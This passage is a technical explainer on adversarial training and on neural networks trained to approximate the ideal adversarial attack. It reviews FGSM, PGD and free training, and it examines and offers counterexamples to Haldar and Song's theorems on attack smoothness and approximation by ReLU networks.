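# Approximating the ideal adversarial attack with a neural network, and the convergence of adversarial training that uses it

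## What is adversarial training, and why replace its attack with a network?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible, and the model trains on the altered inputs. The method dates from the mid-2010s. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) still call it the most widely used strategy for robustness. Its drawback is the extra computation it requires, nearly all of which goes into searching for harmful alterations. Several groups have therefore trained a second neural network to produce the alterations directly. Haldar and Song (2023) set out a mathematical theory of this practice in *On Neural Network Approximation of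 Ideal Adversarial Attack*.

### Models, losses and budgets

A model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of D numbers such as the pixel values of an image. A classifier returns a score for each of several classes, and a regressor returns a quantity such as a house price. Each training input has a correct answer y, and a loss L(f(x), y) measures how far the output is from it. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class, and regressors often use the squared error. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights until the average loss is small.

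A model can have a small average loss and still perform very badly on inputs close to the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a simple classifier of handwritten digits and shifted every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the direction of each shift to do the most harm. The classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. They explain this using a model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving each pixel by a small amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by that amount times the total size of the weights. This total grows with the number of pixels, so the sum can change a lot even though no single pixel moves far.

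Such a shift is an adversarial perturbation, written λ below. The perturbation budget δ is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any one coordinate, so the permitted inputs fill a box around x. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so the permitted inputs fill a ball. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of pixel brightness. Each photograph has 3,072 coordinates, so a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. The same δ therefore allows much larger perturbations under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2.

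### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

min over f of E [ max over ‖λ‖ ≤ δ of L(f(x + λ), y) ]

E stands for the average over the data distribution. For one input and a fixed model, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the model to reduce the average of these worst-case losses, which is called the robust loss. A low robust loss provides a guarantee, because if the worst-case loss at an input is small, no permitted perturbation of that input can make the loss large, whatever method an attacker uses to find it.

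The guarantee depends on finding the maximum. For a neural network, the loss is not a concave function of the perturbation, so it may have many separate peaks inside the budget. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) describes computing the best perturbation as intractable. In practice, adversarial training uses an attack that takes less computation, then updates the model's weights as if that attack had found the maximum.

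### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as linear near x. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A perturbation λ then changes the loss by roughly the sum of the products of its coordinates with those of g. Under an ℓ∞ budget the coordinates do not compete with one another, so the best choice moves each by the full δ in the direction of its gradient:

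λ = δ · sign(g)

One forward pass through the model gives the loss, and one backward pass gives g. For logistic regression, a linear model for two classes, the perturbation computed from g is exactly the worst one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and an attack with δ = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction inside the box, so a single full-size step can miss the maximum loss.

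Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

λ ← Π( λ + γ · sign(∇L(f(x + λ), y)) )

Here γ is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, and Π projects the result back into the budget. For ℓ∞, this means clipping every coordinate to the range from −δ to δ. For ℓ2, it means shrinking any vector longer than δ to length δ, and the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. PGD normally starts at a random point in the permitted set. To make the attack stronger, evaluators run it from several random starts and keep the worst outcome. A single step of size δ from λ = 0 is FGSM. As the steps get smaller, PGD approaches a continuous flow, which Haldar and Song use to connect it with the ideal attack.

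PGD gives only a lower bound on the true maximum loss, because it may miss a perturbation with a higher loss. Experiments suggest that the bound is usually tight. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient steps do not find.

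### What the attack costs

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the model, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Adversarial training with K steps therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Training for Free!*). Gonçalves and colleagues still train with ten steps, which means eleven passes for every one in ordinary training. The computation required once kept most researchers from doing adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs. Two earlier ImageNet projects that Shafahi and colleagues cite used 53 and 128 graphics processors.

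Testing takes even more computation per input. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured robustness in *Fast is better than free* with 50 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. That is 500 gradient evaluations per image, or five million for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Training with FGSM takes two passes per update instead of K + 1, but it is fragile. When Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM from λ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the final model had 0% accuracy under their PGD attack. Starting the single step from a random point raised accuracy to 44%, and lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to 0%. They call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, in which the model becomes robust to the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step attack produces and to little else. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still includes FGSM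 training among its baselines to show which methods escape the collapse. An attack used for training therefore has to be not only fast but also close to the real maximum as the model changes.

### Paying for the attack once

PGD starts a new search from a random point for each input and reuses nothing from earlier searches, even when the inputs are almost the same. Amortised optimisation avoids this repetition. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes it as using learning to predict the solutions of problems that recur in similar form, which can be orders of magnitude faster than solving each from scratch. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over many uses.

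The recurring problem for adversarial attacks is the inner maximisation. For a fixed model, the ideal attack is a rule that gives a worst perturbation for every input and label. An attack network is a neural network λ(x, y) trained to approximate this rule by raising the model's average loss on x + λ(x, y). Once trained, it produces a new perturbation in one forward pass, whereas the test attack above needs 500 gradient evaluations. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) report that their network produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that ran a full optimisation for each example took more than three hours.

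Those times leave out the training of the attack network, which can account for most of the computation. For example, training one for 100 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with one gradient through the model per image on each pass, takes five million gradient evaluations. The 500-gradient attack needs the same number for the 10,000 test images. In this example, the network saves computation only if it is used on more than 10,000 images, and it is a good replacement only if its perturbations are about as harmful as those of the original attack.

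During adversarial training, every weight update changes the model and therefore the ideal attack, so the attack network must be updated too. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial training must keep generating new examples to match the current model. Haldar and Song alternate between updating the model and updating the attack network. In their experiments, each round takes one gradient step on the model to lower its loss under the current attack, then one on the attack network to raise that loss. Both steps send gradients through the model, so a round requires about two forward and backward passes through it, plus the passes through the attack network.

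That is far less computation than the eleven passes of ten-step PGD, but no less than FGSM training. An attack network is worth using in training only if it finds clearly more damaging perturbations than a single gradient step does, and keeps finding them as the model changes. Early opinion was unfavourable. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that training with generator networks was slower than standard training, and that it was hard to build a generator expressive enough to cover the images in ImageNet.

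### Reusing perturbations is a different trick

Shafahi and colleagues cut the cost in another way, without a second network. In their free adversarial training, one backward pass computes two gradients together, one for the model's weights and one for the perturbation, and the algorithm updates both. To give the perturbation several steps, it trains on the same small batch of images m times in a row, and it divides the number of passes over the data by m to keep the total work constant. When the next batch arrives, the old perturbation serves as the starting point. Their results on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, were these:

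| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Free training matched PGD training in about a seventh of the time. However, its stored perturbation is an array of numbers, not a function of the input, so it can't supply a perturbation for an image outside the current batch. Each new batch also starts with values fitted to different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for those values to be a good start and suspected that any nonzero start would work. Their experiments support this, since a random start did slightly better than the previous batch's perturbation.

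The trick is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used it to train 36 image models. A related method appears in interpretability research, the study of how networks compute their outputs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into many simple parts. They tested the split by switching off, wholly or partly, the parts that supposedly did not matter for a given text, with an adversary searching for the most damaging combination. This attack changes the model's parts rather than its input. A full search on every batch would take too much computation, so the team kept one set of attack variables throughout training and updated it three times per batch.

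Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient "but not principled", because training might trap the stored attack at a poor local maximum, where it would no longer expose any fault. For evaluation, they start a new attack on each batch and take more steps. The divergence between the original and altered models' outputs was 0.83 after 20 attack steps and 25.3 after 160, so the number of steps matters a great deal.

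Both of these papers call reusing perturbations "amortising" the inner search, and in a loose sense reuse does spread the search's computation over training. Below, an amortised attack means one that uses most of its computation to train an attack network, which is then applied to inputs it was not trained on.

### Access to the model

Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because they need the model's gradients, and so its weights, for every input they perturb. An attack network that takes only the input and its label needs the model only during its own training, a setting Xiao and colleagues named semi-white-box. Some attack networks also take the model's gradient as an input, so they need the model at every use. In a black-box attack, the attacker never sees the weights. One common method is to craft perturbations on a substitute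 model and hope they also work on the target.

Someone training their own model already has access to it, so the semi-white-box setting appeals mainly for its speed. Access matters more when the attack is used as a test. PGD computes each perturbation for the specific model and input, while an attack network applies a rule fitted earlier to other inputs. Haldar and Song acknowledge this disadvantage when they compare the two. If a model withstands an attack network, the model may be robust or the network may be weak. Running PGD on the same inputs can reveal a weak network, although PGD can also miss the worst perturbation.

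Haldar and Song prove a rate of statistical convergence, meaning that the fitted model approaches the best robust model as the sample grows, provided that training has nearly solved its minimisation and maximisation problems. They assume optimisation convergence, meaning that the training algorithm approaches such a solution as it takes more steps.

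## Can the best attack be written as a function of the input?

An attack network can replace the search for perturbations only if there is a rule for it to learn. Haldar and Song define two attacks on a fixed model f. The pointwise attack is the ideal attack, which solves the inner maximisation separately for each input:

λ\*(x, y) = the λ with ‖λ‖ ≤ δ that maximises L(f(x + λ), y)

The function attack is a single rule. It comes from a class Λ of functions that respect the budget, and it maximises the average loss over the data:

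λ^f = the function λ(·) in Λ that maximises E[ L(f(x + λ(x, y)), y) ]

PGD approximates the pointwise attack. Training an attack network approximates the function attack, with Λ consisting of the functions that the network can compute.

### When one rule does as much damage as separate searches

At any single input, no rule can do more harm than the worst perturbation there. Averaging over the data gives, for every λ(·) in Λ,

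E[ L(f(x + λ(x, y)), y) ] ≤ E[ max over ‖λ‖ ≤ δ of L(f(x + λ), y) ]

The right-hand side is the robust loss. The two sides are equal exactly when the rule gives a worst perturbation at almost every input. The function attack therefore reaches the robust loss if Λ contains such a rule.

For a continuous loss, every input has a worst perturbation, because the permitted perturbations form a closed and bounded set. Whether these perturbations can be combined into a usable function is less obvious. An input may have several worst perturbations, and a rule that picks among them arbitrarily could be too irregular for its average loss to be defined. Mathematicians call a function measurable if it is regular enough to average.

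Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compared four kinds of attacker. One finds the worst point for each input separately, one applies a measurable rule, one perturbs inputs at random, and one shifts the whole data distribution without moving any part of it further than δ. Suppose the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input, meaning that the loss at a point is never lower than the limit of its values nearby. They proved that all four attackers then cause the same expected loss, and that some measurable rule attains it. Every continuous loss meets this condition, including the squared error or cross-entropy of a network built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Since random perturbations do no better than a measurable rule, giving an attack network a source of random noise doesn't help it against a fixed model.

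The proof needs a slightly broader notion of measurability than the usual one, which is based on Borel sets (those built from open sets by countable operations). Pydi and Jog construct a Borel set in three dimensions such that the set of all points within δ of it is not Borel. If a classifier makes its errors on the first set, an attacker can cause errors on the second, whose probability is undefined in the ordinary theory. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) avoids this problem by using a larger family of sets, the universal σ-algebra. Every probability distribution extends to this family, and for any set in the family, the set of all points within δ of it is also in the family. Similarly, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) proved in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* that if a loss is universally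 measurable, so is its worst value within δ of x.

For a fixed model with a continuous loss, the best attack can therefore be written as a function of the input and label. These theorems do not establish how smooth the function is, which affects how well a network can approximate it.

Related results concern a different attack, the one that is optimal when the classifier also responds optimally. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that such attacks exist for a wide range of losses in two-class problems, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) builds on this. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) shows how unstable these attacks can be. It places three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a budget of 1 on the sum of the coordinate changes. The attacker moves all three classes to the origin, so the best classifier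 can only guess, with an error of 2/3. If the third class starts even slightly further left, the attacker can merge only the other two. The error then falls to 1/3, and many attacks are optimal. A hard budget can therefore cause abrupt changes by itself. Kim and Kwon recover a unique optimal attack, for classes with densities and connected supports, by replacing the hard limit with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance.

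### Linear models

Even in the simplest case, the best attack jumps as the input changes. Suppose the model predicts 2x, with x = 0.3 and y = 1, and the attack can change x by at most δ = 0.1. The prediction is 0.6 and the squared loss is 0.16. Raising x to 0.4 cuts the loss to 0.04, while lowering x to 0.2 raises it to 0.36, so the best attack is −0.1.

For a general linear model β·x under an ℓ∞ budget, the squared loss is a convex function of the perturbation, so its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted box. The best corner moves every coordinate by δ in the direction that makes the existing error larger:

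λ\*(x, y) = δ · sign(β·x − y) · sign(β)

FGSM gives the same perturbation, because the gradient of the loss is 2(β·x − y)β. In the example, the gradient is 2 × (−0.4) × 2 = −1.6, so FGSM shifts x by −0.1. For y = 1, the worst perturbation is −0.1 when x is below 0.5 and +0.1 when x is above it, so the attack is piecewise constant. At x = 0.5 the gradient is zero and FGSM makes no change, although a shift of 0.1 in either direction would raise the loss from 0 to 0.04.

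Because of this jump, Λ could not contain the attack if it held only continuous functions. A steep ramp from −0.1 to +0.1 would come close, but a steeper one would always come closer, so none would be best. Haldar and Song therefore look for a class of functions that may jump.

The best attack can also depend on the label. Suppose that inputs at x = 0.3 have y = 1 half the time and y = 0.2 the other half. The worst perturbation is −0.1 in the first case and +0.1 in the second, and the loss is 0.36 in both. A rule that receives only x must use the same perturbation for both, so its average loss is at most (0.36 + 0.04)/2 = 0.20. In their regression experiments, Haldar and Song use an attack network that takes only x, so it can't represent the ideal attack when the same input can have different labels.

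Logistic regression, for which FGSM is also exact, is simpler still. With labels 0 and 1, the loss always rises as the model's score moves away from the correct class, whatever the input, so

λ\*(x, y) = δ · sign(0.5 − y) · sign(β)

For a linear model with two classes, the best perturbation depends only on the label, and FGSM finds it. With three or more classes, FGSM can miss the best perturbation even though the model is linear. For example, suppose a model with a scalar input x gives a score of 0 to the correct class, x to the second class and −2 − 3x to the third. At x = 0 the cross-entropy loss is 0.76 and increases to the right, so FGSM with δ = 2 moves to x = 2, where the loss is 2.13. The loss is higher at x = −2, where it is 4.02.

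### Following the gradient within the budget

For other models, Haldar and Song construct the attack by letting a point move continuously uphill. Fix the model and the label, and write F(x) for the loss at x. The gradient flow is the motion

ẋ = ∇F(x)

where ẋ is the point's velocity. The loss never falls along the path, because it changes at the rate ‖∇F‖². On a bounded domain, the path approaches critical points, where the gradient is zero. The starting points that lead to one critical point form its basin of attraction, and the basins together divide up the whole domain.

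The budget adds a wall around the original input. While the moving point is inside, it follows the plain gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, once it reaches the sphere of radius δ, the construction removes the part of the gradient perpendicular to the sphere:

ẋ = ∇F − (n·∇F) n

Here n is the outward unit normal to the sphere. The point slides along the sphere and stops when the gradient is parallel to n. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each coordinate stops changing once it has moved by δ, while the others continue to follow the gradient.

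The point could also stop at a saddle, a critical point where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. To prevent this, Haldar and Song add a small push within a distance ε of each saddle η. The push points along ν, the direction in which the loss curves upwards most steeply, and has size

exp( −1 / (ε² − ‖x − η‖²) )

They state that the push never opposes the gradient, but this is true on only one side of the saddle. On the other side, the gradient's component along ν is negative, and the push cancels it at a point near η. The flow can stop there instead, so the push moves the stopping point without removing it. This does little harm, because the starting points that flow into a non-degenerate saddle of F have zero total volume.

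The attack is the total displacement after unlimited time:

λ_flow(x, y) = (the limit of the path from x as t → ∞) − x

### PGD and FGSM as steps along a flow

Haldar and Song obtain PGD by replacing the continuous motion with steps. The signed form arises because sign(∇F) raises the loss fastest among moves whose largest coordinate change is 1. FGSM's single step is exact for the squared-error and two-class examples above because moving in its direction never reverses the gradient.

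They add that the signed steps approach their flow as the step size shrinks. *Adversarial flows* (2024) describes this limit more precisely. It treats FGSM and its repeated form as straight-line steps along a different flow, in which every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves at the same speed, and proves that the steps converge to this flow, up to subsequences. In one dimension the two flows follow the same path, but in higher dimensions their paths can differ. For example, where the gradient is (3, 0.1), the ordinary flow moves almost along the first axis and the signed flow moves along the diagonal. The two flows may then end at different peaks, so signed PGD is not simply a coarse version of λ_flow.

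PGD's random starting point keeps it away from saddles. Haldar and Song suggest that PGD escapes them because it processes data in random batches, but when the model is fixed, the gradient for one image normally does not depend on the other images in its batch.

### The flow can climb the wrong peak

Theorem 2.1 in Haldar and Song's paper states that λ_flow is the best pointwise attack under these assumptions:

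- F has continuous second derivatives around almost every point.
- It has finitely many critical points, at least δ apart.
- Every critical point is non-degenerate, meaning that its matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue.
- The push near saddles has a radius ε between 0 and δ.

The proof involves checking that the end of the path meets the standard conditions for a constrained maximum. The first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) require that no small permitted move increases the loss to first order. This means that the gradient must be zero at an interior point, or a nonnegative combination of the outward normals of the constraints that the point has reached if it is on the boundary. The second-order condition requires the loss to curve downwards in the permitted directions in which its first-order change is zero, after adjusting for the curvature of the boundary.

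A point that meets both conditions has a higher loss than all nearby permitted points, but a distant permitted point may have an equal or higher loss. These conditions therefore establish only a local maximum, not the global maximum claimed in the theorem.

The gap is not just a matter of a missing step, because the theorem is false as stated. The following counterexample does not come from Haldar and Song's paper. Let the input be a single number u, with budget 1 and loss

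F(u) = 1.8u² − 0.6u³ − 0.25u⁴

The derivative of F is 3.6u − 1.8u² − u³, which is zero at −3, 0 and 1.2. The second derivatives at these points are −12.6, 3.6 and −5.04, so −3 and 1.2 are local maxima and 0 is a local minimum. F therefore has finitely many critical points, all non-degenerate and more than 1 apart. F can also be a real loss. On the range from −4 to 2, a smooth regressor with error √(F(u) + 2) has squared error F(u) + 2, and rescaling maps this range onto the interval from 0 to 1 that the theorem uses.

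Start at 0.1. The permitted range runs from −0.9 to 1.1. The slope at 0.1 is positive, so the flow moves right until it reaches the limit at 1.1, where the loss is 1.01. At −0.9, the loss is 1.73. Other starting points give these results:

| Start | Flow ends at | Loss there | Worst permitted point | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −1.10 | 2.61 | −1.10 | 2.61 |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.01 | −0.90 | 1.73 |
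| 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.04 | −0.75 | 1.19 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

The flow's perturbation switches direction at 0, the boundary between the basins, while the ideal attack switches at about 0.30, where the best points on the two sides have the same loss. The flow therefore picks the less harmful side for every start between 0 and about 0.30. This shows that basins of attraction don't match the pieces of the ideal attack, even in one dimension.

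### What happens at the edge of the budget

Haldar and Song's Lemma 2.2 states that if ∇F has k continuous derivatives inside the basins, so does λ_flow. The reasoning is sound for motion over a fixed time, since the solution of a smooth differential equation depends smoothly on its starting point. The budget complicates this because the path follows one equation before it reaches the edge and another afterwards. The proof splits the path at the moment it reaches the edge and treats that moment as though it varied smoothly with the starting point.

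The one-variable example shows that the attack need not be smooth even when F is a polynomial. For starting points between 0 and 0.2, the flow stops at the edge of the budget, so the perturbation is 1. For starting points just above 0.2, the flow approaches the peak at 1.2 without reaching the edge, so the perturbation is 1.2 minus the starting point. λ_flow therefore has a kink at 0.2, well inside the basin of the right-hand peak, where its slope changes from 0 to −1.

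With two variables, the edge can also create a jump. Consider

F(u, v) = 2u − u²/4 + v²(3 − 2u)

with budget 1. This loss has a peak at (4, 0) and saddles at about (1.5, 0.79) and (1.5, −0.79). (It rises without limit as v grows at small u, but flattening it far from the starting points below would change nothing.) Without a budget, the flows from (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01) both reach the peak at (4, 0), so the two starts lie in the same basin, as do all the points between them.

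With an ℓ2 budget, the path from (0, 0.01) first runs right and meets the boundary circle near (1, 0.1). It then follows the circle up and stops close to (0, 1), where the loss is about 3.06. By symmetry, the path from (0, −0.01) ends close to (0, −1), so changing the input by 0.02 reverses the perturbation. These endpoints are also the true worst points, so the ideal attack jumps in the same place. The lemma's proof assumes that the constrained path stays in the basin where it began, but here the path leaves that basin as it follows the circle.

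The path that starts at exactly (0, 0) stops at (1, 0), where the loss is only 1.75. Haldar and Song's push has no effect there because (1, 0) is a stopping point on the circle, not a saddle of F itself.

The same loss shows a separate fault in the ℓ∞ construction. From (0, 0.01), the first coordinate reaches its limit at u = 1 and freezes. The second then rises to 1.01, giving a loss of 2.77. By this time the gradient in the first coordinate has become negative, so moving that coordinate back from the edge would raise the loss, up to 3.06. Because it is frozen, the end point fails even the first-order conditions. PGD avoids this because it clips only points that have left the box. The flow should likewise stop a coordinate at its limit only while its gradient points outwards.

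### Why a piecewise smooth model is still reasonable

Although these two proofs fail, the ideal attack can still be piecewise smooth. Suppose that, for inputs in some region, only a few local maxima within the budget could be the worst point, and that each meets the second-order condition. Each maximum then moves smoothly with the input, as long as it stays in the interior of the budget or keeps touching the same limits. The ideal attack follows whichever maximum is highest. It has kinks where a limit starts or stops constraining that maximum, and jumps where two maxima tie for highest. Ties usually occur only on a thin surface of inputs, because the losses at the tied maxima change at different rates as the input moves. In the one-variable example, the ideal attack has a jump at about 0.30 and a kink at −2, where the peak at −3 comes within reach.

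Haldar and Song describe such attacks as piecewise Hölder functions. A function is Hölder smooth with exponent ω if its derivatives up to a certain order are bounded and the highest of them changes in a controlled way. For ω at most 1, this means

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ M‖x − x′‖^ω

for some constant M. For larger ω, a similar bound applies to the highest derivatives, with the fractional remainder as the exponent. The function need only be smooth within each piece, and it may jump between them. Their definition allows any division of the domain into pieces, so it can accommodate the jumps that Lemma 2.2 misses. A kink can be handled in two ways. Leaving it inside a piece limits ω to 1, while placing a boundary there allows a higher ω at the price of an extra piece. The choice affects how large an attack network the approximation theorem requires.

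The PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at similar losses, so an attacker who picks the wrong local maximum may still cause nearly the highest loss. But these near-ties also make it likely that the ideal attack jumps often from one input to the next, sometimes between very different perturbations. An attack network may then cause almost the full robust loss while differing from the ideal attack on many inputs, so how closely it matches the worst perturbations is a poor measure of how much damage it does.

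### Models made of ReLU units

Theorem 2.1 assumes a smooth loss, whereas Haldar and Song's convergence theorem fits ReLU networks to the data. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, with kinks where they meet. The kinks have zero volume, so the network has the required second derivatives around almost every point. But the peaks of the loss tend to lie on the kinks, because the squared error and cross-entropy are convex functions of the input within each region, and a convex function has no isolated peak in a region's interior. The flow's maximum must therefore be on a kink or at the edge of the budget.

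These models can also violate the theorem's requirement of finitely many critical points. If a linear piece of a regressor predicts the right answer at one point, it usually does so along a whole line or surface, so the gradient of the squared error is zero at infinitely many points. The gradient is also zero throughout any region where every unit in a layer outputs zero.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a simpler argument gives the form of the ideal attack without using a flow. The permitted box around x cuts each linear region of the network into a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so some worst point is a corner of one of these polytopes. Each corner is a point where sides meet. Sides that come from the network's regions stay fixed as x changes, while sides that come from the box move with x, so the corner's position is a constant plus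 a linear function of x as long as the same sides meet there.

There are only finitely many combinations of sides, so one can choose an ideal attack that has finitely many pieces and is linear plus a constant on each. For the squared error, the boundaries between pieces satisfy polynomial equations and have zero volume. The linear regression example is the special case in which the network has one region and every corner belongs to the box.

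This is a stronger form of smoothness than Lemma 2.2 was meant to establish, but the number of pieces can be enormous. A first layer of 50 units with two inputs, the size in Haldar and Song's classification experiments, can divide the plane into as many as 1,276 pieces before the deeper layers divide it further. A layer of 3,072 units on the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image could in principle create 2^3072 pieces. The ideal attack is very simple within each piece, so most of the difficulty for an attack network is learning where the pieces meet.

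## How large must a network be to imitate the ideal attack?

For a fixed model, the ideal attack is usually smooth within each of many regions of the input space, with jumps between them. The network size needed to imitate it depends on how smooth the attack is within a region, how close the data come to the jumps, and how many dimensions the data fill. Haldar and Song combine these three factors in one theorem. Its exponents are reasonable, but the proof needs conditions that they do not state.

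### Smoothness within a piece

The Hölder inequality given earlier covers exponents ω up to 1. For any ω, let k be the largest whole number strictly below it. Some constant M must bound the derivatives of the function h up to order k, and those of order k must also satisfy

|∂h(x) − ∂h(x′)| ≤ M‖x − x′‖^(ω−k)

For example, between −1 and 1, √|x| has exponent 1/2 because its slope becomes infinite at 0. The function |x| has exponent 1, and x|x| has exponent 2 because its derivative, 2|x|, has a kink but no jump.

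A function with a larger ω is easier to approximate because polynomials fit it better. The Taylor polynomial of degree k matches h and its first k derivatives at one point. Within a cube of side γ around that point, the polynomial's error is of order γ^ω. For γ = 0.1, the error is about 0.1 if ω = 1 and about 0.01 if ω = 2.

The function sign(x) jumps from −1 to 1 at 0, so it is not Hölder continuous with any exponent on an interval around 0. But it is constant on each side of the jump, so it is piecewise Hölder with every exponent when the boundary between the pieces is at 0.

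### Why a ReLU network misses the jump

A ReLU network always computes a continuous function. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017) point out in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* that it therefore can't approximate a function with jumps to a small maximum error. At a jump from −1 to 1, any continuous function is wrong by almost 1 or more at some points close by, however large the network. It can only make the region of large error narrow. With σ(z) = max(0, z), two hidden units give the ramp

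r(x) = σ(100x + 1) − σ(100x − 1) − 1

This function equals −1 up to x = −0.01, equals 1 from x = 0.01 onwards, and rises with slope 100 in between. It agrees with sign(x) except where 0 < |x| < 0.01. A slope of 1,000 would make this region ten times narrower but would require larger weights or more layers.

For an attack, the values on the ramp may be much less harmful than the values at either end. For the earlier model that predicts 2x, with y = 1 and δ = 0.1, a ramp passes through a perturbation of 0 at x = 0.5, where the loss is then 0 instead of 0.04. However, if inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the ramp is 0.02 wide, the average loss falls by only about 0.0006, from a robust loss of 0.57.

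### The dimension of the data

An attack network only has to be accurate where there are data. To measure how much space the data fill, let N(γ) be the smallest number of cubes of side γ that cover them. A line segment needs about 1/γ cubes and a filled square about 1/γ², whatever the dimension of the space around them. In general, N(γ) grows roughly as 1/γ^d, where d is the Minkowski dimension of the data. Formally, d is the infimum of the exponents a for which N(γ)·γ^a tends to zero as γ shrinks to zero.

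The definition also applies to sets that are not smooth. The Koch curve, a jagged snowflake edge, consists of four copies of itself, each a third of the size. It therefore takes four times as many cubes to cover the curve when the cubes are a third as wide, which gives a dimension of log 4 / log 3, or about 1.26.

In *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Nakada and Imaizumi (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension d of two image collections from 30,000 images each. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, three methods gave 13, 29 and 37. For CIFAR-10, which they treat as having 1,024 coordinates, the methods gave 26, 28 and 9. These estimates are far below the number of pixels, but they differ by a factor of about three for each collection, which matters because d appears in an exponent below. The estimates also apply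 only at the scale of the spacing between sampled images. At a fine enough scale, random noise in every pixel would make the data fill all D dimensions.

### The approximation theorem

Theorem 3.1 in Haldar and Song's paper concerns a piecewise Hölder function h with exponent ω and data of Minkowski dimension d. For a small error ε, it states that some ReLU network has these properties:

- It has on the order of ε^(−d/ω) nonzero weights, and a width of the same order.
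- Its depth does not depend on ε, and its largest weight grows no faster than a power of 1/ε.
- Every coordinate of its output is within ε of h at all data points outside a failure region.
- The failure region has a probability of order ε^(1/ω).

Corollary 3.2 states the same result in terms of network size. With W nonzero weights and a width of similar order, the error is of order W^(−ω/d) and the failure region has probability of order W^(−1/d). If h has no jumps, there is no failure region.

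The theorem treats h as a function of x alone, while the ideal attack also depends on the label. With a fixed set of classes, each class can have its own function. In Haldar and Song's classification experiments, the attack network has a shared first part followed by a separate output part for each class. A continuous label becomes another input, which can raise d by 1.

An approximation can also exceed the budget slightly. Under an ℓ∞ budget, clipping each output to the range from −δ to δ prevents this. ReLU units can clip exactly, and clipping never increases the error because the ideal attack is already within that range.

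### How the proof builds the network

Most of the construction comes from Nakada and Imaizumi, who proved the same relation between error and network size for functions without jumps. Haldar and Song add the second of these steps:

1. Cover the data with cubes whose side γ is proportional to ε^(1/ω). Since the data have dimension d, this takes about γ^(−d) cubes, or ε^(−d/ω).
2. Discard every cube that meets a boundary between pieces. The discarded cubes form the failure region.
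3. In each remaining cube, replace h with a Taylor polynomial. Its error is of order γ^ω, and so of order ε.
4. Approximate the polynomials with ReLU units.
5. Switch each polynomial off outside its own cube, and combine them all.

The fourth step needs multiplication, which ReLU units can't do exactly. But a product follows from squares, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and a ReLU network can approximate a square using sawtooth functions. Let g be a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g repeatedly doubles the number of teeth each time, and for x between 0 and 1,

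x² = x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − g(g(g(x)))/64 − …

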